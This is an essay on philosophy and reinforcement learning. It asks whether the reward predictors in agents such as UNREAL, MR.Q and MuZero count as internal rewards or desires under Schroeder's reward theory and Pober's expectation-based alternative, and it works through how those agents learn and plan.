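# Learned reward predictors in MuZero, Dreamer and other model-based agents: do they count as internal reward?

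## What the question asks: reward, desire and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Some of these programs also learn a model of the world they act in, including how much reward to expect from an action in a given situation. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses such predictions to compare possible moves. Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains on sequences of events that its own model generates. Both compute an internal number for how good a possible next step would be, and they favour futures with high numbers.

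Whether a predicted reward counts as an internal reward depends partly on what a reward is. On a theory that the philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed and later developed with Nomy Arpaly, a thing is a reward for a creature only because of how the creature responds to it internally, and to desire the thing for its own sake is to respond to it in that way. If he is right, whether a predicted reward is a reward or only a forecast of one depends on where the number goes inside the agent and what it does there. One could object that a forecast of reward is no more a reward than a forecast of rain is rain, but this assumes that reward, like rain, occurs or fails to occur regardless of what anyone has predicted, which Schroeder denies.

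### Reward, value and planning

Haas describes the basic setup in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. An agent selects actions according to a rule called its policy. Its environment is everything outside it, meaning everything it cannot change at will. As the agent acts, the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent's objective is to maximize the total reward over time.

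Haas uses coffee to explain how reward differs from value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it is necessary for getting the coffee, so it has high value and no reward. For example, a kitchen robot might receive a reward of 0 for grinding, 0 for brewing and 1 for pouring a cup. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards reduced by a discount, here a factor of 0.9 per step. From the start, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A value function, also called the critic, is a learned estimate of the return from each state. A perfect one would give 0.81 for whole beans, 0.9 for ground beans and 1 for a full pot.

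A world model is a learned network that predicts what follows from an action. Given whole beans and the action of grinding, the robot's model outputs ground beans and a reward of 0; given a full pot and the action of pouring, it outputs a full cup and a reward of 1. The part that outputs the reward is the reward predictor, and its output is the predicted reward. The observed reward is the one the robot actually receives from outside. By feeding the model its own outputs, the robot can produce an imagined trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and predicted rewards that never took place. Planning is comparing such trajectories before acting. In the robot's imagined trajectories, grinding, brewing and then pouring scores 0.81, while brewing the whole beans scores 0, so the robot grinds. The predicted reward of 1 for pouring has determined this choice before the robot has made any coffee.

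The value function has to come from somewhere, and Haas borrows a weather example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton to explain how agents learn one. A forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather on Monday could wait until Saturday and then correct Monday's method. Temporal-difference learning corrects sooner. If Monday's forecast gave a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60, the forecaster lowers Monday's figure straight away, by comparing one forecast with the next. Put reward into the comparison and the result is the learning signal:

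learning signal = reward + discount × next value − present value

or, in symbols, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s is the present state and s′ the next one. Say the robot's value function gives 0.5 for whole beans and 0.9 for ground ones. When the robot grinds, the signal is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. A positive signal raises the estimate for whole beans and, in agents that train their policy on the same signal, makes grinding more likely next time. A negative signal does the opposite.

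Two terms in this formula matter in what follows. The *reward term*, r, is what counts as obtained at this step. The *expectation term*, V(s), is subtracted. The discounted next value is added to the reward, but it is itself a forecast, learned from earlier reward terms. It explains how the signal can be positive when nothing has been obtained, as when the robot grinds its beans. It also explains an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, which *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) describes at length. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left-hand lever when a light blinked. In early trials, their midbrain dopamine neurons fired when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. The light had raised the next value. The juice was exactly what the monkeys' brains had predicted, so the reward and expectation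 terms cancelled out.

### Constituting something as a reward

Schroeder first set out his theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). On his account, a creature has an intrinsic desire for P, a desire for P for its own sake, when it uses its ability to represent P, in perception or in thought, to constitute P as a reward. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Arpaly and Schroeder write that an intrinsic desire regarding P "is to constitute P as a reward or a punishment". Appetites constitute P as a reward, and aversions constitute it as a punishment. P is a state of affairs, such as that there is coffee in the cup, or that the death penalty ends. They use "reward" as a technical term. "What makes something a reward is that it triggers a specific sort of learning", they write, and they mean the sort that the formula above describes. In a passage that Atheist Ethicist's *The Reward System Theory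 of Desire* (2018) quotes, they also say that a creature desires P if its representations of P act directly on its reward system to make a positive learning signal more likely.

That is a more demanding condition than it looks, and also, in some respects, a laxer one.

On this view, a desire is a matter of how a creature is organised, so it can exist while inactive. A sleeping person still wants her children to do well. Pober compares such a standing desire to a light bulb with a switch. The representation of P throws the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the bulb is there whether or not it is lit.

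Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire requires only that representing P *tend to contribute* to a signal. The trained monkeys surely still wanted the juice, although their neurons did not respond to it. The juice still added to the reward term, but the expectation term subtracted the same amount. Arpaly and Schroeder measure the strength of a desire by the size of this contribution, whatever the final signal.

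The contribution also has to be direct. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* describes intrinsic desires as representations that can go on sending reward signals "independently of their continued association with representations of other objects". The blinking light contributes to learning signals too, but only because juice follows it, so it will lose its effect if the juice stops. A state of affairs therefore qualifies only if it contributes to the signal through the reward term, not just through the next value.

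Schroeder allows that inorganic units could do what neurons do in us, as long as the mathematics of reward-based learning correctly describes the system they make up.

Schroeder argues that learning is the essence of desire, although wanting something seems to have much more to do with trying to get it or being pleased when it comes. He treats desire as a natural kind, like gold or water. We know desire by its familiar effects on action, feeling and thought, and he looks for whatever in the brain causes all of them. He concludes that the cause is the dopamine-releasing structures of the midbrain. These structures send out the learning signal, and they influence the regions that control voluntary movement and the region he takes to be the seat of pleasure. On this view, action and pleasure are effects that desire normally has in animals like us, rather than its essence.

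Tan's *Can machines have desires?* collects cases meant to distinguish three theories of desire, based on action, pleasure and learning. The case against the action theory is the Weather Watchers, creatures invented by the philosopher Galen Strawson. They cannot move, but sunshine delights them and thunderstorms frighten them, and it seems natural to say they want the sun. Tan's evidence against the pleasure theory is a 1991 study of heroin addicts in hospital, who would press a lever three thousand times in forty-five minutes for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, though they had rated that dose as worthless in a separate study. They would not press it for saline. An experiment on rats by Bao, Chan and Merzenich supports the learning theory. When the researchers played a tone and then stimulated the dopamine structures, the rats' auditory cortex reorganised itself to process that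 tone better. When they blocked the dopamine receptors there, the cortex did not reorganise. The paper goes on to apply the theory to a program that balances a pole.

The rat experiment is good evidence that dopamine drives learning. The morphine study is weaker evidence about reward than Tan thinks. The addicts worked for the drug, so something motivated them, but it might have been an inflated expectation with little reward behind it. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves say something close to this about addiction, as discussed below.

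According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Many philosophers find this outlandish, but it also makes the theory worth applying to software, because nobody has to settle first whether the software feels anything.

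The word "reward" raises a further worry. Schroeder argues, roughly, that to reward people is to give them something they desire, and that we learn from the science of reinforcement learning what reward is, so we also learn from it what desire is. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* objects that "reward" changes its meaning along the way. In ordinary speech, a reward is something deserved, or at least consciously worked towards, whereas psychologists use the word for whatever reinforces behaviour. The objection is fair, and it applies with more force to machines, where "reward" is simply what engineers call a certain number. An agent does not acquire desires because its programmers chose that name for a variable, so if the reward theory is to attribute desires to the agent, it must do so on the basis of how the agent learns.

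The most widely held theory of desire ties it to action: to desire P is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring P about. Its critics cite Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but takes no pleasure in it, can give no reason for it, and does not seem to *want* the radios on. Good-based theories treat desire as an evaluation. On these theories, to desire P is to believe that P is good or, in Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie's version, for P to appear good. Critics object that rats seem to want to get away from cats without representing anything as good. Both theories would probably find desires in a planning agent more readily than Schroeder's would, because such an agent has something like the required disposition, and a number that ranks outcomes looks a little like an appearance of goodness. On either theory, it does not matter whether the agent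 ever learns from that number. De Font Reaulx has recently departed from Schroeder in a different way, proposing that reward signals inform an agent about what has basic value but do not constitute that value. Observed reward would then also be a kind of evidence, which would make it less different from a forecast.

### An objection about timing

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks they have picked the wrong ones. The system continually computes the reward it is receiving now and the reward it expects next. Pober places desire with expected reward rather than with received reward, where Arpaly and Schroeder place it.

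Pober starts with two invented diners. Marge is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness to her host, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he adored as a child, but when he bites into it he finds it far too sweet. If desire goes with received reward, Marge had wanted frog legs all along and Homer had not wanted the bar since he was a boy, which sounds wrong. Pober concedes that the cases are not fatal to this view, because people can be mistaken about exactly what they want. Marge may always have wanted things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do, and Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar still had it.

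Pober's argument from timing is harder to answer. Desire is supposed to move us to act, and we act before we get what we want. The received side responds to P only when P arrives, too late to explain why Homer unwrapped the bar. Only the expected side is active at the right moment. Pober concludes that to desire P is to expect that P will be rewarding, where the expectation belongs to the reward system and need not match what the person believes. If he is right, we should look for desires in forecasts of reward.

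Arpaly and Schroeder have an answer to the argument from timing, because they never defined desire by its power to cause action. A desire can cause action indirectly, by shaping, through past learning, the expectations that now produce it. They also have a reason for keeping desire out of the expected side, since desires, unlike predictions, are neither true nor false. Pober replies that a desire and a prediction can share the same content but have opposite directions of fit, meaning that the agent should revise the prediction and act on the desire. A post on The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* goes further and holds that desires can be correct or incorrect, because they represent how valuable an option is.

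The dispute affects how much blame addicts deserve. Both sides take the neuroscience to show that addictive drugs make the reward system overestimate how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder infer that part of what drives addicts is not a desire of theirs, and that they deserve less blame for what it makes them do. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is itself the desire, so this excuse fails. Richard Holton, reviewing Arpaly and Schroeder's 2014 book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts the excuse for a different reason. He thinks cravings merely reveal that the addict's desires are very strong.

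Pober's argument assumes that nothing can register as received until it has happened. That is true of a monkey waiting for juice, but it need not be true of an agent with a world model. Its builders can train it on imagined trajectories, in which the reward predictor supplies the value of the reward term before any outcome occurs, or without one.

### Three tests

Textbooks place reward outside the agent. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat the computation of reward as external even when it happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change. A learned estimate of reward inside the agent is therefore bound to attract attention.

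The idea is more appealing when one thinks about animals. Haas reports what the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward, which is that an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself how rewarding they are. Schroeder's theory fits this picture. In his account of the brain, regions that represent the world pass their results to the orbitofrontal cortex, which sorts them into rewarding and punishing and informs the dopamine system. The textbook agent has no such stage. It receives its reward ready-made and can get a 1 for coffee without representing coffee at all. But a reward predictor does have the right inputs and outputs, since it takes in a representation of a situation and produces a number for how rewarding the situation is. The theories above suggest three tests of whether it also has the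 right role.

*Does the agent represent a state of affairs P?* A desire is a desire *that* something be so, but a predicted reward of 0.7 is not, on its face, about coffee or anything else. Any content has to come from the internal state from which the predictor computes the number. Schroeder requires only that this state be about something, belong to the creature's perception or thinking, and be able to pass its output to the reward system. Even so, a learned internal state might only group together all the situations that yield the same reward, and then it would be hard to name a P beyond the arrival of reward itself.

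*Does the predicted reward enter a learning signal as its reward term, or only as a forecast?* A reward predictor is trained by comparing its output with observed reward. If it outputs 0.7 for a full cup and a reward of 1 arrives, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training nudges the output upwards. Here the learner subtracts the predicted reward as an expectation, so the comparison with a rain forecast is right. But the builders can also use the same number as r in the other formula, so that the signal becomes predicted reward + discount × next value − present value. A full cup that exists only in the model can then raise the value of the states that led up to it and strengthen the habit of grinding beans. The predictor may be the same network with the same weights in both cases, but for Schroeder's theory the difference in how its output is used is what counts.

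*Does the predicted reward guide choice?* Arpaly and Schroeder do not require this, so it needs a separate test. Action-based theories rely entirely on this criterion, and Pober relies on it heavily. Suppose one kitchen robot plans with its reward predictor but learns only from the coffee it actually makes, so its predicted reward guides choice but never serves as a reward term. A second robot trains its policy on imagined trajectories at night and acts straight from that policy by day. Its predicted reward serves as a reward term but does not guide choice at the moment of action. Schroeder's theory favours the second robot's predictor as a possible location of a desire. Pober's argument from timing favours the first robot's, although his full definition also requires that cues for P drive learning, and in the first robot the value function fits that description.

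## Agents that predict reward but never use the prediction: UNREAL and MR.Q

The two kitchen robots each use predicted reward, one for choosing and the other for learning. A third robot could train a reward predictor in the usual way but never use its output. This can still help the robot, because correcting the predictor also adjusts the layers of the network beneath it, which the rest of the robot shares. Engineers call this an auxiliary task, meaning that a network learns to predict something for the effect on the shared layers rather than for the prediction itself.

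### Guessing the next reward

The best-known early example is UNREAL, a DeepMind agent from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih et al., 2016). It builds on A3C, an agent that learns a policy and a value function from observed reward. A3C's first layers turn each screen image into a list of numbers, called features. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier images, combines these features with the last action and the last observed reward. The policy and the value function both take its output as input.

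UNREAL adds three auxiliary tasks, one of which is reward prediction. Three consecutive frames from the agent's recent past each pass through the first layers, which the policy also uses, and a small separate network takes the results and gives probabilities that the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Training adjusts both the small network and the shared layers to make the right answer more probable. In Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes and arenas where DeepMind tested the agent, an apple might be worth 1 and the maze's goal 10, while a lemon gives a small negative reward. For the predictions to be accurate, the shared layers have to distinguish an apple just ahead from a bare wall, and the policy can use that distinction too.

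Rewards in such mazes are rare, so a network that always predicted zero would be right nearly every time and would learn very little. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore split the agent's last 2,000 steps into those with a reward and those without, and sampled equally from both.

This makes the guesses systematically wrong about the real maze. Suppose one step in a hundred brings a reward, and a red blob appears in the frames before 80 per cent of rewarded steps and 10 per cent of the others. In the maze, a reward follows a red blob about 7 per cent of the time (0.008 out of 0.107). In the balanced sample, a reward follows 89 per cent of the time (0.8 out of 0.9), and the network learns this second figure. The error would be serious if anything relied on the forecast, but the predictor only shapes the features. This, Jaderberg and colleagues write, "keeps us free to bias the data distribution".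 They did not skew the sample when they gave the value function extra training on stored experience, because the policy learns from the value function.

To see what each task contributed, they ran versions of the agent with some of the tasks switched off. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* gives these average scores over 13 Labyrinth levels, as a percentage of an expert human's:

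| Agent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A3C alone | 54 |
| A3C + extra value training | 57 |
| A3C + reward prediction | 72 |
| A3C + reward prediction + extra value training | 79 |
| A3C + pixel control | 81 |
| UNREAL (all three) | 87 |

Pixel control means learning to make parts of the screen change as much as possible. Reward prediction alone raised the score by 18 points, from 54 to 72, which is a large gain from a number that the agent discards. Each score is the average of an agent's three best runs, so all the scores are somewhat high. The experiment also did not test an agent with the other two tasks but without reward prediction, so we cannot tell how much reward prediction contributes to the full agent. Extra prediction does not always help. When A3C had to reconstruct its input images instead, it learned faster at first but ended up with worse scores than plain A3C, probably, the researchers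 suggest, because most of an image has nothing to do with reward.

### MR.Q

MR.Q, a more recent agent, relies far more heavily on auxiliary prediction. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) describe developing it as a single algorithm that would work across very different tasks without using a world model to plan. MR.Q learns most of what a world model contains but does not use it as a world model.

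The agent has an encoder, which turns the current state into a list of numbers, and a second encoder, which combines that list with an action into another list, z. From z, simple weighted sums predict the reward, the encoding of the next state, and whether the episode will end. The encoders learn by reducing a total error:

encoder loss = λ₁ × reward error + λ₂ × next-state error + λ₃ × termination error

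where the λs are fixed weights, and the procedure adds up the errors over several successive steps. The value function learns separately. It takes z as its input and follows the usual learning signal, with observed reward as the reward term and, as a standard precaution against optimism, the lower of two estimates as the next value. The policy learns to pick actions that the value function rates highly. Predicted reward appears in the encoder loss and nowhere in the learning signal. The agent compares no imagined trajectories before acting, and its policy and value function do not learn from any.

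In theory, this works because a z that can predict the next reward and the next state's encoding contains most of what is needed to estimate value, and the errors in those two predictions set an upper bound on the error in the value. Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments, from simulated robots to Atari games, with the same settings throughout, and it performed competitively with specialised agents. They also tested it without the predictions, but they removed all three at once, so there is no figure for the reward predictor alone to compare with UNREAL's.

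*Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changed how MR.Q's encoders learn about the next state and which past experiences they learn from. The resulting agent, DR.Q, generally matched or beat MR.Q across 73 control tasks, and it still trains a reward predictor only for the encoding. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained MR.Q on 200 tasks at once and compared it with Newt, a large agent that plans with a world model. MR.Q learned faster early on, with a normalised score of 0.11 against 0.08 after two million steps, though both finished at about the same level. On 28 tasks new to both agents, MR.Q reached 0.62 after further training, and Newt 0.55.

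Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit people credit to planning comes from the representations that prediction produces. But a plain agent with no encoder and no predictions also matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they tried it, so Newt may simply have been a weak baseline. MR.Q did beat the plain agent in three of the four groups, which suggests that the predictions help.

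### What the tests say

Both agents probably meet the first test, at least modestly. UNREAL's shared layers must respond differently to frames with an apple nearby to distinguish a positive next reward from none, and Schroeder does not require a rich representation. It is harder to say how much such an internal state represents besides reward, and that question is more pressing for MuZero.

The second test needs more care because the guessing task contains a subtraction that looks very like a learning signal. Jaderberg and colleagues compare the task to learning a value function with a discount of 0. With γ = 0, the learning signal's formula becomes r − V(s), observed reward minus expected reward, which is essentially the error that corrects the guess. But the predicted reward serves as V(s) here, the expectation term, and the error only changes what the network will predict next time. An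 unexpected apple makes the network more likely to predict apples in similar frames, but this correction does nothing to strengthen the left turn that led to the apple. Another signal does that, and it takes its reward term from observed reward.

The answer to the third test is no, because neither agent's policy takes the predicted reward as input. UNREAL's policy uses the recurrent network's output, and MR.Q's uses the encoded state, so deleting the reward predictor from a trained agent would not change how it plays. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the general pattern for auxiliary parts, which run only during training and do not affect how the agent acts afterwards.

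The rival theories agree that the reward predictions in these agents are not desires. Pober looks for desire in expected reward, but means the expectation that drives action and learning, which in these agents is the value function. A theory that ties desire to action also excludes the predictions, because the agent never uses them to choose actions. MR.Q's reward predictor is internal to the agent, it has to be reasonably accurate for the method to work, and an agent trained without such predictions would behave differently. These facts don't make its output a reward. Similarly, a thermometer fitted inside a boiler to help calibrate another instrument is not part of the thermostat, because the thermostat doesn't use its reading.

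UNREAL does use internally computed rewards, but in a different auxiliary task from reward prediction. In pixel control, the training procedure divides the screen into a grid and treats the amount of change in each cell as a reward, from which a separate auxiliary policy learns. In a variant called feature control, the reward is the activity of a unit in the agent's own network, which is closer to Schroeder's picture of a representation feeding the learning signal. These auxiliary policies never choose the agent's actions, but Schroeder cannot dismiss them on that ground, since on his theory a creature that never moves can still have desires. Someone who holds the theory therefore has more reason to look for a desire for changing pixels in UNREAL than to look for a desire in its reward predictions. That seems to me more a problem for the theory than a discovery about UNREAL.

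### Do features decide what an agent cares about?

One might reply that all this looks for influence in the wrong place. The predicted reward may go nowhere, but the errors in it have shaped everything the policy perceives. An agent can only pursue distinctions that its features draw. If MR.Q's encoder gave the same z to a full cup and an empty one, no policy downstream could prefer the full cup. On this view, reward prediction has settled what the agent is able to care about, and that is already a large part of settling what it cares about. (A related view locates an agent's values in the way it divides up states, for which MuZero is the better case.)

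The first half of this is right, and the scores of 54 and 72 support it, but the second half does not follow. Suppose a programmer swaps two labels in UNREAL's guessing task, so that the network learns to output "negative" before apples and "positive" before lemons, and leaves the observed reward alone. The two output units exchange roles, and the shared layers receive the same corrections as before. The agent would therefore learn the same features and go after apples just as readily, even though its reward predictor forecast a loss every time it approached one. The corrections carry information about which frames lead to different outcomes, but not about which outcome is better. The agent gets that from the observed reward in its other learning signal.

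In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent learns during training to predict its teammates' future rewards. The stated purpose is to keep information about the teammates in the agent's memory, which training on its own reward alone might not do. This gives the agent better knowledge of its teammates, which a rival could use just as well, but it doesn't make the agent care about their rewards.

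The reply still has some force when the observed reward fits more than one goal. Suppose that in training the full cup always stands on a blue tray. The robot then gets the same reward whether it goes for full cups or blue trays, and which of them the policy ends up tracking may depend on which its features pick out more readily. An auxiliary task could well determine which one that is. But that would make the task one of the causes of what the agent comes to pursue, and a cause of a desire need not itself be a desire.

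### Giving the predictor a reader

If the wiring is what matters, it should be possible to change the verdict on MR.Q's predicted reward by connecting it to something. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made such a connection, for purely practical reasons. They kept MR.Q's way of learning and replaced its way of acting. Instead of following the policy, the agent now imagines many short sequences of actions and scores each one:

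score = r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + γ² r̂₂ + γ³ × value of the last imagined state

where r̂ is the predicted reward at each of three imagined steps. It carries out the first action of a high-scoring sequence and then plans again.

At first, adding planning made MR.Q worse. On five standard simulated-robot tasks its score fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the level of TD3, an older agent, and it also did worse in two of the three other groups of tasks. Chang and colleagues attributed the drop to the value function rather than the learned model, which was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a similar agent that benefits from planning. Planning led the agent to actions that the policy would not have chosen, and the value function, which is trained on the actions the policy would take next, overestimated their results. When the researchers used the lowest of ten value estimates instead of the lowest of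 two, and adjusted a few settings, the new agent, MRS.Q, scored 1.54 on the same five tasks and 0.58 on simulated humanoids with hands, where MR.Q had scored 0.31.

MRS.Q trains its reward predictor on the same kind of error as MR.Q, but it also uses the predictions to help choose actions, so it passes the third test. It still fails the second because its value function learns from observed reward, the same arrangement as in the first kitchen robot.

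## MuZero on Atari games: searching ahead with predicted rewards

MRS.Q chooses its actions using predicted rewards and learns from observed ones. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also chooses actions using predicted rewards, but it is then trained to repeat those choices. If a predicted reward makes MuZero turn left, it also makes MuZero more likely to turn left in similar situations later, at least until experience corrects the prediction. Predicted reward therefore has some influence over MuZero's learning, but it is hard to decide whether this is the kind of influence that makes something a reward.

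*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) tests MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where the reward is the points scored. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead in board games with a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero receives only screen images and points, not the rules, so it has to learn a model good enough to search with.

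### Three functions and a search

The model consists of three functions. The *representation function* turns the last 32 screens and their accompanying actions into a hidden state, which for Atari is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The *dynamics function*, which contains the reward predictor, takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy, which here is a probability for each action. The hidden states don't have to resemble the game or mean anything in particular, as long as the predictions are accurate.

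The dynamics function can generate too many trajectories for MuZero to follow them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures one branch at a time. Each round of the search, called a simulation, goes as follows.

1. Starting from the present hidden state, follow the most promising action at each step until the path reaches a future that the tree does not yet contain.
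2. Call the dynamics function once to get the predicted reward and hidden state for that new step, and the prediction function once to get its policy and value.
3. Add up the path and update the averages of every action along it.

The sum in the last step is

total = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹ rₗ + γˡ v

where the r's are the predicted rewards along the path, l is its length and v is the value of the state at its end. Each action in the tree keeps a running average of the totals of the paths that went through it, counting from that action onwards. When the search decides which action is "most promising", it gives each one a score:

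score = average total + policy's probability × √(all visits so far) ÷ (1 + visits to this action) × 1.25

The constant grows very slightly with the number of visits. The second half of the score favours actions that the policy gives a high probability and that the search has not tried much yet. As an action's visits increase, this part shrinks and the score depends mostly on the average total. The search rescales the averages before using them, so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

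After 50 simulations MuZero picks an action at random, giving a higher probability to actions the search visited more often. Early in training, an action with 40 of the 50 visits has an 80 per cent chance of being picked. By the end of training, DeepMind has made the choice favour the most-visited action more strongly, and the same action has a chance of over 99 per cent if a single other action received the remaining 10 visits.

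### A choice that flips

In an invented example, the agent can go after a prize two steps away (action A) or take a smaller one now (action B), with a discount of 0.9.

| Path | First predicted reward | Second predicted reward | End value | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.2 ≈ 0.66 |
| A, with a lower forecast | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.27 |

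With the first set of forecasts, MuZero chooses A. If the dynamics function predicts 0.3 instead of 1 for the distant prize, MuZero chooses B, and the choice changes when that forecast drops below about 0.74. No prize has arrived in any of these cases, and the game itself may be the same in all of them.

The real search averages the results of its simulations. If nine simulations go through A to the prize and one goes through A but misses the prize, for a total of 0.1, the average for A is 0.82. DeepMind also used a discount of 0.997 for Atari, much closer to 1 than in this example, so a prize two steps away keeps almost all its value. Even with these details, the predicted reward still helps determine the agent's action before the agent takes it.

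### Where the numbers go in training

MuZero stores the games it plays. To learn from them, the training procedure picks a moment in a stored game and runs the model forward five steps, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the model's three outputs with three targets:

loss = reward error + value error + policy error + a small penalty on large weights

The target for the predicted reward is the observed reward at that step. The target for the value is

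z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

where the u's are the next ten observed rewards and ν is the search value, the average total that the search found when the agent reached the tenth step. The target for the policy is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

These three lessons differ when, for example, MuZero takes action A from the table and the second reward is 0.4 instead of the predicted 1. The reward predictor's error is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so training lowers that prediction. The value target also falls, to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if we use a two-step target for simplicity and the search value at the end is 0. But the policy target does not change. If the policy had given A a probability of 30 per cent and the search gave it 40 of its 50 visits, training pushes the policy from 30 towards 80 per cent, even though A has just done worse than B was expected to do. This is because the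 visits were counted before the reward arrived, and the policy error contains no reward term. The low reward affects the policy only later, when better predictions have changed the search results.

An ordinary agent that trains its policy on the learning signal would have become less likely to pick A after such a disappointment.

Predicted reward also enters learning through ν, the search value at the tenth step, which averages totals that include the rewards the model predicted for later steps. If the search typically looks five steps ahead, the value target covers ten steps of observed reward, five steps of predicted reward and an end value. Because the network learned that end value from earlier targets built the same way, about a third of all the steps behind the estimate use predicted rewards. A predictor that overestimated every reward by 10 per cent would therefore inflate the agent's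 values by roughly 3 per cent, and more practice would not remove the error unless the predictor improved.

The predicted reward is better read as part of a forecast than as a reward term, though the arithmetic alone doesn't settle this, since the sum adds it to the observed rewards as a term for a later step. It stands in for a reward that has not yet been observed. It has the same role as Tuesday's forecast in Sutton's weather example, which corrects Monday's forecast of Saturday's weather without being Saturday's weather. As the agent moves on, the ten-step window moves with it, and observed rewards replace the predictions for the steps it actually takes.

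MuZero Reanalyze, a variant DeepMind designed to learn from less experience, removes this route. Its value target uses five observed rewards instead of ten, and ends with an estimate from a recent copy of the value function instead of the search value. It also searches old moments from stored games again with its latest model and, for 80 per cent of its updates, trains the policy on the new results. Predicted reward can therefore affect the policy without the agent making a move or receiving anything new. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025) classifies MuZero as decision-time planning, as opposed to background planning, in which an agent uses its model to improve a policy ahead of time. That describes how MuZero acts, but its policy learning, especially in Reanalyze, involves a good deal of background planning.

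### How much the search matters

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero reached a median score of 2,041 per cent across the 57 Atari games, on the usual scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100 per cent. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which uses no model, had a median of 1,921 per cent from nearly twice as much play, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. The Reanalyze version of MuZero reached 731 per cent with a hundredth of the experience. UNREAL, which predicts reward but discards the prediction, scored 250 per cent with slightly more experience than Reanalyze and with settings tuned for each game.

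MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where human testers average 4,753 points, probably because the game gives its first points only after a long, exact sequence of moves. A reward predictor trained only on rewards of zero will tend to predict zero, and when every forecast is zero, the search gives little basis for preferring one move to another.

These scores don't show what the predicted rewards contributed, but some of DeepMind's further experiments give a better indication. The researchers varied the number of simulations per move in fully trained agents. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, and then stayed flat or dipped a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model is too inaccurate for longer searches to help. With a single simulation, the agent follows its policy and predicted rewards don't affect its choice,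 yet it still played well. The researchers suggest that by the end of training the policy has absorbed the benefits of searching.

That result concerns only a finished agent, and search can matter more during training. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers also varied the number of simulations per move during training, then tested every agent with 50. Agents trained with more simulations learned faster and reached much higher final scores. Even six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. Throughout training, searching beat following the policy alone by a steady margin, as one would expect if the policy keeps improving toward a search that remains slightly better.

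The most dramatic comparison replaced MuZero's whole training method with Q-learning, which learns a value for every action and does no searching. On *Ms. Pac-Man* this version matched R2D2's final score but learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. In the main results, R2D2 scored about 42,000 on this game and MuZero about 243,000. Schrittwieser and colleagues conjecture that search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets do. They may be right, but the change also removed the reward predictor and its effect on the shared layers, and UNREAL's results show that this effect can be large without any search. The gap between the two versions therefore overstates what searching with predicted rewards achieves.

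### TD-MPC2 and Newt

Later agents separate choosing from learning more clearly. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) controls simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint, so it can't build a tree with one branch per action. Instead it draws random sequences of actions from a bell curve, scores each one as MRS.Q does, shifts the curve towards the best sequences and draws again. After a few rounds it carries out the first action of a sequence from the final curve, then plans again at the next moment.

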